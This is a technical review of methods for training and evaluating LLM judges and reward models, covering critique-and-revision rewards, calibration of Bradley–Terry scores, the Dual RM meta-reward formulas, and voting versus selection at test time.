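In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained separate models to give feedback on answers to open-ended queries and to edit those answers. Three to five annotators each wrote 50 to 250 words of comments on an answer, and other annotators edited it using the three sets of comments that agreed most. The researchers left out answers that most annotators had rated as perfect or not helpful, because a perfect answer can't be meaningfully improved and an unhelpful one needs rewriting from scratch.

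Even the human editors sometimes changed what they thought needed changing instead of following the feedback. Those edits were unsuitable as demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues used them as examples of what an editing model should avoid.

An early version of the editing model also often returned the original answer unchanged. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training objective encouraged this. It rewards the model for predicting each piece of the edited text, and copying is usually right because human editors leave most of the text alone. To discourage copying, they built training pairs in which a good edit was preferred to an unchanged copy or to an edit that ignored the feedback.

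The complete system generated several drafts, comments and edits for each query. In March 2025 it scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, where a language model grades answers to difficult user queries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 90.4. The score reflects the extra sampling as well as the editing, so it doesn't show how much the edits contributed alone.

Good editing doesn't have to make answers much longer. The human edits lengthened answers to general queries by an average of only 34 characters, from about 1,715, and programming answers by 782 characters. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase in programming answers to added comments, explanations and handling of unusual cases.

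### Training critics on the revisions they cause

A critic model can be trained on whether its critiques lead to better answers. This is easiest for programming, where the revised program can be run. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a critic according to whether that program works. For answers that can't be checked this way, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) generates several revisions from each critique and rewards the critique by how often a revision is preferred to the original. Using several revisions makes the reward depend less on any one unusually good or bad revision.

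Whether a revision succeeds is an incomplete signal for training a critic. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that critics rewarded only for successful revisions could become too conservative and encourage the model to keep its answer, which preserves correct answers but leaves wrong ones unfixed. *RefCritic* (2025), which works on mathematics, rewards the critic both for judging a solution correctly and for helping the model improve it.

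*ProCrit* (2026) also combines these two rewards for the narrow task of detecting sarcasm in images with text. The model that revises the answers stays frozen while the critic trains, so later improvements can't come from a better reviser. Feedback that produces no visible improvement counts as neutral, which discourages the critic from giving generic advice.

A better revision still doesn't prove that the critique was good, because the reviser might ignore it and fix something else. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) addresses this by defining three alternative rewards:

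- Critique quality rates the critique alone, including whether it is specific and actionable.
- Outcome gain compares the answers before and after revision, without considering the critique.
- TAIScore considers the critique and both answers, and asks whether the critique found a real weakness, the reviser acted on it, and that aspect improved.

Dual RM's scorer takes only the answers as input, as in outcome gain, so it could give credit to a vague comment if the reviser found the real fault without help.

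### Who measures the improvement

The choice of measure can make a poor critique look useful. While training their rubric generator, Ding and colleagues had a model revise its answers using each generated rubric R. Part of the rubric's reward was the average of

S(a′, R*) − S(a, R*),

where a is an original answer, a′ is its revision, and S is the share of available points it earns under R*, a rubric written by human experts. The generated rubric thus earns a reward only if following it improves the answer by an independent standard.

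Ding and colleagues also tried a version without human rubrics, which replaced R* with R. This makes the measure circular, because a rubric that required only a friendly greeting would receive the full reward if the original answers had no greeting and every revision added one. When rubrics from this version guided Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, the model scored 24.69% of the available points, below the baseline's 26.33%. This version also dropped a reward for resembling human rubrics, so circular measurement may not be the only cause of the lower score.

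The evidence favours revision when the reviser has been trained to use feedback, the critique identifies a substantive fault that the reviser can fix, and the measure of success is independent of the critique. The evidence for specific critiques is less direct than for trained revisers, because none of these experiments varied specificity alone. For an answer meant for a user, revision should also beat fresh attempts that use the same amount of computation.

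Dual RM focuses each revision on a named criterion and uses a separate scorer, but its training objectives cover planning and judging, not revision. If the judge copied the original answers, as Wang and colleagues' early editing model often did, the quality shift would be zero for every criterion, even the important ones.

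## Scoring how much a revision changed the quality

Dual RM values a criterion by how much the scores change when the judge revises the answers to satisfy it. For example, answer B to the savings query assumed an interest rate of 3%. If the scorer gives the original answer 1.0, and gives it 3.0 after the judge adds a question about the rate, the quality shift is 2.0. We can convert that shift into a probability, but only under conditions that revised answers may not meet.

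### From a score difference to a probability

The Bradley–Terry formula compares any two answers to the same query, so the two can be an original and its revision. Write Δ for the quality shift, s(revised) − s(original). The formula then becomes

P(revised preferred to original) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)),

and solving it for Δ gives

Δ = log(P / (1 − P)).

The quantity on the right is the log-odds that people prefer the revised answer.

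| Quality shift | Odds for the revised answer | Probability that people prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 to 1 | 27% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 54.6 to 1 | 98% |

A shift of 2.0 means we would expect people to choose the revised version of B in about 88 of 100 comparisons. Increasing the shift from 0 to 2 raises this expected share by 38 percentage points, while increasing it from 2 to 4 raises it by only 10.

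The probability describes how consistently people would choose the revision, not how much better it is. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a larger gap between two scores means a more reliable preference. If a revision only corrects one misspelt word, perhaps 95% of people would prefer it, which corresponds to a shift of 2.9, but hardly anyone would value the change much. Adding the question about the interest rate could matter far more to the user and still produce a smaller shift, because some people would prefer just the estimate.

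### Calibration

A scorer is calibrated if people choose the revised answer as often as it predicts, for example in 88% of the cases where it predicts 88%. High accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. If we multiply all of a scorer's scores by three, every comparison keeps the same winner, but the shift of 2.0 becomes 6.0 and the predicted probability rises from 88% to 99.8%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends testing a scorer's calibration as well as its accuracy on comparisons held out of its training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer when an application needs a trustworthy probability. The simplest kind divides every score difference by a constant. If people chose the revision in only 70% of the cases with a shift of 2.0, dividing by about 2.4 would lower the predicted probability to match.

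Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry scorers on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. Each test query had four answers, one of them correct. They converted a scorer's four scores into probabilities, sorted these predictions into ten bins, and compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of its answers that were correct. A bin with an average prediction of 88% in which 70% of the answers were correct would have a gap of 18 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

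Better calibrated scorers tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a high leaderboard rank is weak evidence that a scorer's probabilities are right. The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four. Because Bradley–Terry scores can be negative, the results are probabilities only if Thies and colleagues exponentiated the scores first, and it is unclear whether they did. The test also involved picking one correct answer from four, which is a different task from judging whether people prefer a revision to its original.

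Research on reward models has paid little attention to this kind of check. The position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) lists calibration-aware testing as one area where closer collaboration with researchers who study evaluation metrics could improve reward models.

Two settings in Dual RM suggest that its meta-rewards are not literal log-odds. For DPO training, Liang and colleagues kept a pair of judgements only if their meta-rewards differed by more than 20. As log-odds, 20 would mean odds of about 485 million to one, which no set of human comparisons could support. They also convert meta-rewards into a "confidence" for each criterion, using a formula with an adjustable temperature. The average confidence of the trained judge's top criterion is 0.78 at a temperature of 1, 0.37 at 5 and 0.23 at 10. The meta-rewards are the same in each case, so the confidence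 depends heavily on the temperature the developers choose.

A stretched scale doesn't change how criteria rank on a single pair, because dividing every shift by the same constant preserves their order. The stretching matters when developers set a threshold or report a probability.

### Comparing different queries

Bradley–Terry training depends only on score differences between answers to the same query. A scorer could add 10 to the score of every answer about savings and nothing to answers about poetry without changing its training loss. An answer about savings that scores 12 may therefore be worse than an answer about poetry that scores 3.

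Subtraction removes this offset. If B's scores were 11.0 and 13.0 instead of 1.0 and 3.0, the quality shift would still be 2.0. But the same shift can mean an 88% chance that the revision is better for one kind of query and a 70% chance for another, if the scorer is overconfident on the second.

Thies and colleagues found signs of such differences. When they ranked scorers by calibration, the order matched the accuracy ranking most closely for safety and for noticing off-topic answers, and least closely for mathematics and precise instructions. They suggest, but didn't test, that a scorer's confidence is less informative in mathematics because one small error can make an answer entirely wrong. The pattern is a reason to check calibration separately for each kind of query before pooling quality shifts.

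### What else a revision changes

Even a calibrated scorer doesn't show which of several changes made people prefer the revision. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *RATE* when they tried to measure how scorers respond to single attributes of a text, such as length or sentiment. They had GPT-4o rewrite each text to change only one attribute, but it often changed other things too.

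In one experiment the attribute was whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect its quality. The researchers added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these, with typos in about 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o removed the opening "It" so that the review began with a consonant, but it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so correcting the typos seems to explain the whole increase.

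That increase is 2.0, the same as the shift for answer B. A judge that adds a question about the interest rate may also fix the grammar or improve the layout, and the quality shift attributed to the criterion includes the effects of these other changes.

Reber and colleagues solve the problem by rewriting the first rewrite and comparing those two texts, leaving out the original. GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both. For the film review, the difference is −5.6 − (−5.6), or zero. As they added typos to a larger share of words, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from one rewrite moved further from it. But in a second experiment, on whether length affects a sentiment classifier, the estimate from one rewrite was nearly correct and drifted only as length and sentiment became more strongly correlated in the data.

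For the savings query, the judge would add the question to B, then remove it from the new version, and the scorer would compare those two texts. With ten criteria this means 40 revisions per pair instead of 20. The method also rests on two assumptions:

- The side effects of rewriting don't depend on whether the model is adding the attribute or removing it.
- The side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present.

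Even then, the errors cancel on average over many texts, whereas Dual RM has to rank criteria on a single pair. Some criteria are also awkward to reverse, such as factual accuracy, where the model would have to add an error to undo an improvement.

A scorer may also be less reliable on revised text that is unlike anything in its training data. That data usually consists of human comparisons between answers that models wrote directly for a user. A revision that follows a judge's comments line by line may contain phrases that respond to the comments and make no sense to the user, and the training data may not include human judgments of such text.

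### Three formulas for the meta-reward

Dual RM's developers considered three ways to combine the scores into a meta-reward. Let s1 and s2 be the scores of the original answers and r1 and r2 the scores of their revisions. The verdict J is 0 if the judge prefers answer 1 and 1 if it prefers answer 2.

| Formula | Case | Meta-reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Any verdict | r1 + r2 |
| Relative | J = 0 | r2 − s2 |
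| Relative | J = 1 | r1 − s1 |
| Consistency | J = 0 and r1 > r2 | r2 − s2 |
| Consistency | J = 0 and r1 < r2 | r1 − r2 |
| Consistency | J = 1 and r1 < r2 | r1 − s1 |
| Consistency | J = 1 and r1 > r2 | r2 − r1 |

Direct is the total score of the two revised answers. Relative is the change in quality of the answer the judge considered worse. Consistency equals Relative if the revised answers rank in the same order as in the judge's verdict. If they rank in the opposite order, Consistency is instead a penalty equal to the difference between their scores.

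Suppose the original answers score 3.0 and 1.0, and the judge tries three criteria, A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Answer 1 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
| Revised answer 1 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Revised answer 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Direct | **7.2** | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Relative | 2.2 | **2.9** | 0.4 |
| Consistency | **2.2** | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Direct selects A because its two revised answers have the highest total score. The original scores sum to 4.0 for all three criteria, so Direct ranks the criteria in the same order as the combined quality shift of both answers, which is 3.2, 3.0 and 2.6. Comparing Direct scores between queries is meaningless because of the offsets described above.

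Relative selects B, whose critique raised the weaker answer from 1.0 to 3.9. It gives C only 0.4 because C's verdict marked answer 1 as the one to revise, and answer 1 was already good.

Consistency also selects A. Under B and C, the revised answers rank in the opposite order to the verdict, so both receive a penalty.

The verdict strongly affects two of the formulas. Suppose C led to the same revised answers but the judge had preferred answer 1. Direct would still give 6.6, but Relative would give 2.2 instead of 0.4, and Consistency would give 2.2 instead of −0.2, level with A. Direct gives the same score whether the verdict is right or wrong. Relative usually gives a right verdict a higher score, because a poor answer has more room to improve than a good one, but a wrong verdict can still score well if the revision greatly improves the better answer.

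Routine polishing also affects the formulas differently. If every revision gains 1.0 because the judge tidies the prose, Direct rises by 2.0 and Relative by 1.0 for every criterion, so the rankings don't change. Under Consistency, only criteria in the first case for each verdict gain the 1.0. Where a penalty applies, both revised scores rise equally, so the distance between them doesn't change. An irrelevant criterion can therefore earn a positive meta-reward just because the verdict was right and the judge tidied the prose.

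### Expectation and observation

Liang and colleagues describe the meta-reward as the difference between the improvement the judge predicted and the change the scorer measured. They compare this to how people predict the result of an action, see what happens and adjust their beliefs to reduce the error.

The formulas contain no such prediction. The judge never predicts how much a revision will improve an answer, and only its verdict enters the calculation. The training also favours higher meta-rewards, whereas minimising a discrepancy would push them towards zero. If a judge predicted a shift of 1.0 and the scorer measured 2.9, the prediction error would be 1.9, but Relative would count the outcome as excellent.

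A formula closer to the description would have the judge predict a shift e for each revision and reward it with −|e − Δ|. This might make the judge better at forecasting scores, but it would be a poor way to find important criteria, because a judge could pick a trivial criterion, correctly predict no change, and receive the maximum reward of zero. The published formulas favour large improvements, which probably suits Dual RM's purpose better than the theory Liang and colleagues give for them.

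Consistency treats the verdict as a kind of forecast, checking whether the answer the judge preferred still scores higher after both answers are revised. But the verdict was about the original answers, and the judge wrote its critique to fix their flaws.

### When the weaker answer overtakes the stronger

Criterion B's critique improved the weaker answer by 2.9, the largest gain any criterion produced for a single answer, but improved the stronger one by only 0.1. This left the weaker answer ahead by 0.8, so B ranks last on Consistency.

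The savings query could easily produce this result. If the judge prefers A and revises both answers to ask for missing information, B will have both the question and a calculation the user can adapt, so many people would then prefer B. The criterion would get a negative meta-reward even though it describes exactly what B lacked.

The penalty also starts abruptly. Suppose answer 1 scores 3.1 after revision. The meta-reward is 2.0 if answer 2 scores 3.0, but −0.1 if it scores 3.2. A slightly different choice of words could cause this 0.2 difference, which moves a criterion from the top of the list to near the bottom.

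This is most likely to happen with criteria that actually explain the preference. If A was better only because it asked for the rate, adding the question to B removes A's whole advantage, and minor differences decide which revised answer scores higher. Over many pairs, such criteria should still earn a higher average meta-reward than irrelevant ones, but the ranking on any single pair is partly luck. If the order reverses half the time by a small margin, the average in this example is a little under 1.0, compared with roughly zero for an irrelevant criterion that changes neither answer.

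The penalty has some justification, because when the order reverses, the judge may have preferred the wrong answer in the first place, as in C, or copied good material from one answer into the other. Consistency can't distinguish these cases from a successful repair, because the penalty depends only on the verdict and the revised scores. One alternative would be to check the verdict against the original answers' scores, then measure the improvement regardless of the final order. B would keep its 2.9, and C would still receive a penalty.

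### How Liang and colleagues compared the formulas

Liang and colleagues used the RewardBench test described earlier, in which Qwen3-32B judged each pair by one criterion at a time, to compare the formulas. Skywork-Reward-V2 was the scorer, and each formula ranked the criteria. Plotting average accuracy against rank gives a curve for each formula. If a formula is good, its highest-ranked criteria should be much more accurate than its lowest-ranked ones.

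They report that Consistency gave a smooth and stable ordering, and they adopted it for GRPO training. Average accuracy also rose with more criteria to rank, from 85.76% with 10 criteria per pair to 93.23% with 60.

The accuracy gap between a formula's top and bottom criteria is an imperfect measure of how good the formula is. If formula A's top criteria are right 90% of the time and its bottom ones 50%, while formula B's are right 92% and 80% of the time, A has a gap of 40 points and B has a gap of 12. Yet B is better for anyone who wants to use the top criterion. A wide gap is more useful for DPO, which needs clearly bad training examples as well as good ones.

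A larger problem is that the scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2, gets 96.4% of RewardBench right on its own, more than the judge achieved even with 60 criteria to choose from. Suppose the judge returned copies of the original answers instead of revising them. Consistency would be zero for every criterion whose verdict agreed with the scorer's order and negative for the rest. If the originals scored 3.0 and 1.0, the penalty would be −2.0. The top-ranked criteria would then have the scorer's verdict, which is right 96.4% of the time. The accuracy curve would slope steeply downward although no answer had improved.

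To measure what the revisions contribute, researchers would need to compare Consistency with a simpler rule that ranks criteria by whether their verdicts agree with the scorer on the original answers. Liang and colleagues compared it with the order in which the judge wrote the criteria, a much easier baseline to beat. Their tests with weaker scorers give some evidence of how much the method depends on the scorer's accuracy, and the next section covers them with other evidence on test-time computation.

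### Where the chain of verifiers ends

The Dual RM paper says its method grounds the judge's reasoning in observable outcomes "without external supervision". No user sees the revised answers, so the outcome is the scorer's number rather than, for example, whether a user found an answer helpful. The scorer was trained on human labels, so using it to check the judge ultimately relies on those labels.

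This saves a good deal of labour, because once a scorer exists, it can rate the 20 revisions for each pair without anyone reading them, and no annotator has to decide whether a critique is sound. Developers still need preference labels, however, and Liang and colleagues recommend that they keep collecting them to strengthen the scorer, which should then improve the judge.

This arrangement also passes the scorer's mistakes on to the judge. If the scorer overrates long answers, a critique that tells the judge to add detail will get a high meta-reward even if the user didn't want more. Adding criteria won't correct this error, because the same scorer rates them all.

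### Other ways to grade a judge's work

Another approach compares the judge's critique with a human-written one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* illustrates this with a question about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge chose the better answer because of its structure and stated that both answers were factually correct, but a human critique pointed out historical errors in the worse answer. The judge reached the right verdict but missed the main reason for it.

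By this measure, correct verdicts often come with flawed critiques. In tests on HelpSteer3, this happened with 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44.2% of those from a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters.

Dual RM might catch the error in the French Revolution example. Revising for structure would leave the historical mistakes in place, so quality should change less than it would after revising for a criterion such as accuracy. But if the model also corrected the history while reorganising the answer, structure would get the credit for the improvement, much as the vowel did in the film review.

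The same study compared ways of recognising a sound critique on 49 examples that the researchers had labelled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73.5% of the time when asked directly whether each critique was correct, and 91.8% of the time when it compared the main points with those in the human critique. For the smaller GPT-5-mini, the figures were 49.0% and 85.7%. The exact values are uncertain because each example counts for about two percentage points, but with the comparison the first model judged 9 more critiques correctly and the second 18 more. This supports Dual RM's design, which does not rely on another language model's unaided opinion of a critique.

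When a judge is graded on agreement with a human critique, making a valid point that the annotator didn't mention can lower the judge's grade. This grading also requires written critiques, which few preference datasets contain. The researchers therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the grade from the query, both answers and the judge's critique, and used it on data that had only preference labels.

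MetaRM is given the critique, so in principle it can learn to give a low score to a critique that reaches a good verdict for a bad reason. Dual RM's scorer isn't given the critique, so it can do this only if the revision turns out worse. But MetaRM needs human-written critiques for training, while Dual RM can use a scorer trained on ordinary preference pairs. Neither study compared the two methods on the same critiques.

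## Using more computation at test time: sampling, voting and selecting criteria

A judge that assesses the savings query ten times may write ten different judgements. Suppose six favour answer B because it contains a calculation, and four favour answer A because it asks for the interest rate. A majority vote will choose B. A system that selects the best judgement might choose A, if it ranks asking for the interest rate as the most important criterion. DeepSeek-GRM combines judgements, while Dual RM selects one. A judge can also use extra computation to reason for longer before giving a single verdict.

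### Adding up scores

To combine k judgements from DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek add up its scores for each answer i:

total(i) = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k).

The answers are shuffled before each judgement so that none benefits from always coming first, and the judge writes new criteria each time. Suppose three judgements give answer A scores of 7, 6 and 8, and answer B scores of 7, 7 and 6. Counting wins produces a draw, because each answer wins once and they tie once. Answer A leads by 21 to 20 on total score.

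Some of DeepSeek-GRM's judgements will be poor, so a scorer called the meta reward model can rate them first. The system then discards the lowest-rated half and adds up the scores from the rest. The table gives average scores over four benchmarks.

| Judgements per item | Adding up all of them | Adding up the best half |
|---|---|---|
| 1, greedy | 69.9 | – |
| 1, sampled | 67.9 | – |
| 8, sampled | 70.6 | 72.0 |
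| 32, sampled | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain from plain voting comes from the first eight judgements. Going from 8 to 32 judgements requires generating four times as much text and adds only 0.4 points.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. A developer who wanted only one judgement might use greedy decoding, in which the judge picks the most probable word at each step. Sampling adds randomness so that the judgements differ, which lowers the score of a single judgement by two points. Using 32 votes adds 3.1 points to the score of a single sampled judgement but only 1.1 points to the greedy score. A conventional judge built on the same base model scored 67.8 with greedy decoding and 67.6 with eight votes, so voting didn't fully make up for the loss from sampling.

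The meta reward model improves the score more than extra votes do. With it, eight judgements score 72.0, one point more than 32 judgements without it. The filtering takes fairly little computation because the meta reward model processes each judgement without generating text.

Liu and colleagues also varied how many of the 32 judgements to keep. The average was 71.5 with only the best one, 72.7 with the best eight, and 72.8 with the best 16. These averages hide a large difference between benchmarks:

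| Judgements kept, out of 32 | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| Best 16 | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| Best 1 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

PPE Correctness contains problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, while RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. One sound derivation may settle a mathematics problem, but judging helpfulness may require several points of view. The study didn't test this explanation.

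Sampling more judgements does little to make up for knowledge the judge lacks. On PPE Correctness, DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8 with greedy decoding and 60.4 with 32 votes, but 91.6 when given the correct solution.

Liu and colleagues also compared sampling with using a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge reached 88.5% with 32 votes, while a 671-billion-parameter version reached 88.4% with one judgement. The smaller judge had an advantage because the larger one was trained without the reinforcement learning stage. The larger model also uses only some of its parameters for each word, so one of its judgements probably takes less computation than 32 from the smaller model.

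With a single run, developers can get some of the benefit of repeated sampling by reading the probability the judge assigns to each possible score. If it gives 60% to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8, the mean is 7.4, which is more informative than the 7 it would write. This works less well when the judge reasons in writing before scoring. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) shows that such reasoning can do harm by narrowing the distribution. After arguing for a 7, a judge may assign almost all the probability to 7, so the mean adds little.

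### When the majority is wrong

Voting helps only when each judgement is more likely to be right than wrong. If five independent judgements are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each sample is independently correct with probability p, a majority vote of five is correct 84% of the time at p = 0.7, but 32% at p = 0.4. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples grows, the chance that the vote picks the more probable answer approaches 100%, even if that answer is wrong.

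A judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will help, because the chance of a correct judgement varies from pair to pair. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on 60% of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average accuracy of 73%. A majority vote over nine independent judgements is almost always right on the easier pairs, but accuracy on the harder ones drops to 27%, so the average falls to 71%. With unlimited votes it would fall to 60%.

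This may explain a mixed result in the Dual RM paper. When Liang and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on one criterion at a time, they also took a majority vote over up to nine criteria. Voting improved accuracy on the Chat and Safety subsets but reduced it on Chat Hard and Reasoning. They suggest that different criteria capture conflicting aspects of quality, which makes a simple vote unstable.

Voting improved DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on both subsets where it hurt Dual RM's judge. Accuracy rose from 78.3% with greedy decoding to 81.8% with 32 votes on Chat Hard, and from 83.8% to 86.9% on Reasoning. The models and their training differ, and so does the content of a vote. Each DeepSeek-GRM vote is based on a whole set of criteria, whereas each vote in Dual RM's test applied a single criterion, so a minor criterion counted as much as an essential one. On the savings query, "gives a figure", "shows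 the calculation" and "answers directly" would outvote "asks for missing information" by three to one.

Voting can also withstand more mistakes in solving mathematics problems than in comparing two answers. Wrong solutions to a mathematics problem often differ from one another, so the right answer can win with 40% of the votes if no wrong answer gets more than 30%. When a judge compares two answers, every mistaken vote goes to the same wrong verdict, so the right verdict needs more than half the votes.

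### How much independent evidence the votes contain

The formula for five votes assumes that the judges' errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far the errors of nine models from seven families depart from independence. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

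Kohli converts the correlation between the models' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The k judges are worth k independent votes if φ is 0 and only one if φ is 1. The measured value of φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

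The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation with the same error patterns but independent votes, the panel would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99% for independent judges. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent voting.

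Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the annotators disagreed. This may exaggerate the problem, because a reasonable minority reading counts as a shared error if all nine models choose it. But the result was similar for preference pairs from RewardBench, where the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.51 votes. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

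Both studies combined different models, whereas DeepSeek-GRM and Dual RM each take all their judgements from a single model. Repeated judgements from one model share its gaps in knowledge, so their errors are probably at least as correlated as those of different models. With a correlation of 0.4, eight judgements would be equivalent to 2.1 independent votes, and 32 would be equivalent to 2.4. This is consistent with DeepSeek-GRM's small gain beyond eight samples.

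### Selecting one criterion

Selection can succeed even when most judgements are wrong, as long as at least one is right and the system can recognise it. If five independent judgements each have a 40% chance of being right, a perfect selector would succeed 92% of the time, which is the chance that at least one is right. A majority vote would succeed 32% of the time.

Real selectors make mistakes, and these soon limit accuracy when there are only two possible verdicts. Once the list includes judgements in favour of each answer, choosing a judgement means choosing the winner. Adding more criteria makes the list more likely to contain both verdicts, but it doesn't make the selector better at telling which is right.

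Dual RM selects the criterion with the highest meta-reward. On RewardBench, the untrained Qwen3-32B rose from 85.76% with 10 criteria to 93.23% with 60. It could have improved simply because a longer list more often contained a judgement that agreed with the scorer.

Liang and colleagues also tested selection with an 8-billion-parameter judge trained in three ways. The table compares judging by a single criterion with selecting the best of ten, on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models.

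| Training | RewardBench, one criterion (%) | RewardBench, best of ten (%) | RM-Bench, one criterion (%) | RM-Bench, best of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.6 | 88.3 | 67.5 | 80.7 |
| DPO | 86.1 | 89.4 | 70.6 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | 88.4 | 91.1 | 72.9 | 77.4 |

Selection helped in all six cases, but it changed the ranking on RM-Bench, where the supervised judge was the weakest with one criterion and the strongest with ten. Its advantage over the GRPO judge came from mathematics (80.2% against 73.9%) and code (75.2% against 63.3%), while the GRPO judge was better on chat.

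One explanation is that GRPO makes the judge concentrate on criteria that scored well in training, which improves its first choice but leaves less variety to select from. The paper doesn't measure variety, so this is a guess. In any case, the judge that works best alone isn't necessarily the best source of candidates, so developers who plan to use selection should compare judges with selection switched on.

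### What the judge adds to the scorer

All these selection results used a strong scorer, Skywork-Reward-V2. To test how much the results depend on the scorer, Liang and colleagues had five scorers select among the GRPO judge's ten criteria on RewardBench. The judge alone, using one criterion, reached 88.4%.

| Scorer | Scorer alone (%) | Judge with this scorer selecting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
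| Skywork-Reward-V1 | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM-v0.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| LLaMA-3-Tulu-2-8B-UF-Mean-RM | 74.5 | 89.5 |

Developers who only want the right verdict would do better to ignore the judge and compare the two original scores from either Skywork scorer. Skywork-Reward-V2 must have been right on at least 5.3% of the pairs where the full system was wrong. In those cases, either all ten judgements reached the wrong verdict or the meta-reward ranked a wrong one first.

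Each of the three weaker scorers was less accurate alone than the system it guided. The paper highlights a gain of 15 points over the weakest scorer's own accuracy, but the judge without any scorer was already 13.9 points more accurate than that scorer, and selection added the remaining 1.1. Among the scorers in the table, accuracy alone varies by 21.9 points, while the accuracy of the full system varies by only 1.6, so most of the performance comes from the judge.

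A weak scorer can also make the judge less accurate on some kinds of query. The weakest scorer was right on 59.2% of Chat Hard pairs, and using it for selection lowered the judge's accuracy there from 82.0% to 80.9%. On Safety, it was right 61.6% of the time, but using it for selection still raised the judge's accuracy from 88.3% to 89.1%.

The judge therefore offers some protection against a scorer that turns out to be weak. A scorer that gets 96.4% on RewardBench may do much worse on unfamiliar queries, and developers may not know in advance which queries those are. The judge also gives a written reason for its verdict, which a scorer can't do.

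The comparison lacks a majority vote over the same ten judgements. The 88.4% baseline uses one judgement and selection uses ten, so some of the improvement may come from the extra judgements. If a plain vote also reached 89.5%, the weakest scorer and the revisions would have contributed nothing. The earlier voting test is not a substitute, because it used the untrained Qwen3-32B. A second useful control would be the simpler rule from the previous section, which favours judgements that agree with the scorer about the original answers and needs no revisions.

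### Counting the cost

Dual RM's judge uses 31 generations to select among ten criteria: one for the list of criteria, ten for judgements and 20 for revised answers. The scorer rates the two original answers and the 20 revisions, for 22 scorings. With n criteria, selection takes 1 + 3n generations and 2 + 2n scorings, provided the judge writes all the criteria in one list.

| Method | Generations per pair | Scorings per pair |
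|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 8 judgements, best half | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements, best half | 32 | 32 |
| Dual RM, 10 criteria | 31 | 22 |
| Dual RM, 60 criteria | 181 | 122 |

These counts are only a rough guide to the compute required. A revised program may be far longer than a critique, and scoring takes much less compute than generating either because the scorer produces only a number. Still, rating 100,000 pairs with ten criteria would take 3.1 million generations, which is a serious obstacle to using selection while training an assistant.

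The methods also differ in how long a user or training run must wait. DeepSeek-GRM's judgements are independent, so they can run in parallel. Liu and colleagues expect eight parallel judgements to add little delay, although they take eight times the computation of one. Dual RM must generate criteria, then judgements, then revisions, so it needs three sequential rounds of generation even with unlimited hardware.

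With about as much computation as Dual RM uses for ten criteria, a developer could sample 31 complete judgements and vote, or filter them with a meta reward model. Liang and colleagues don't compare these approaches, so it is unclear whether revising answers is a better use of the computation than judging the original answers more often.

### Reasoning for longer

Many recent language models can reason at length before they answer, and developers can switch this on or off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared the two modes in Qwen3 models and found that judges were more accurate with reasoning. Better prompts helped judges that didn't reason, but they helped less than reasoning did and used computation less efficiently.

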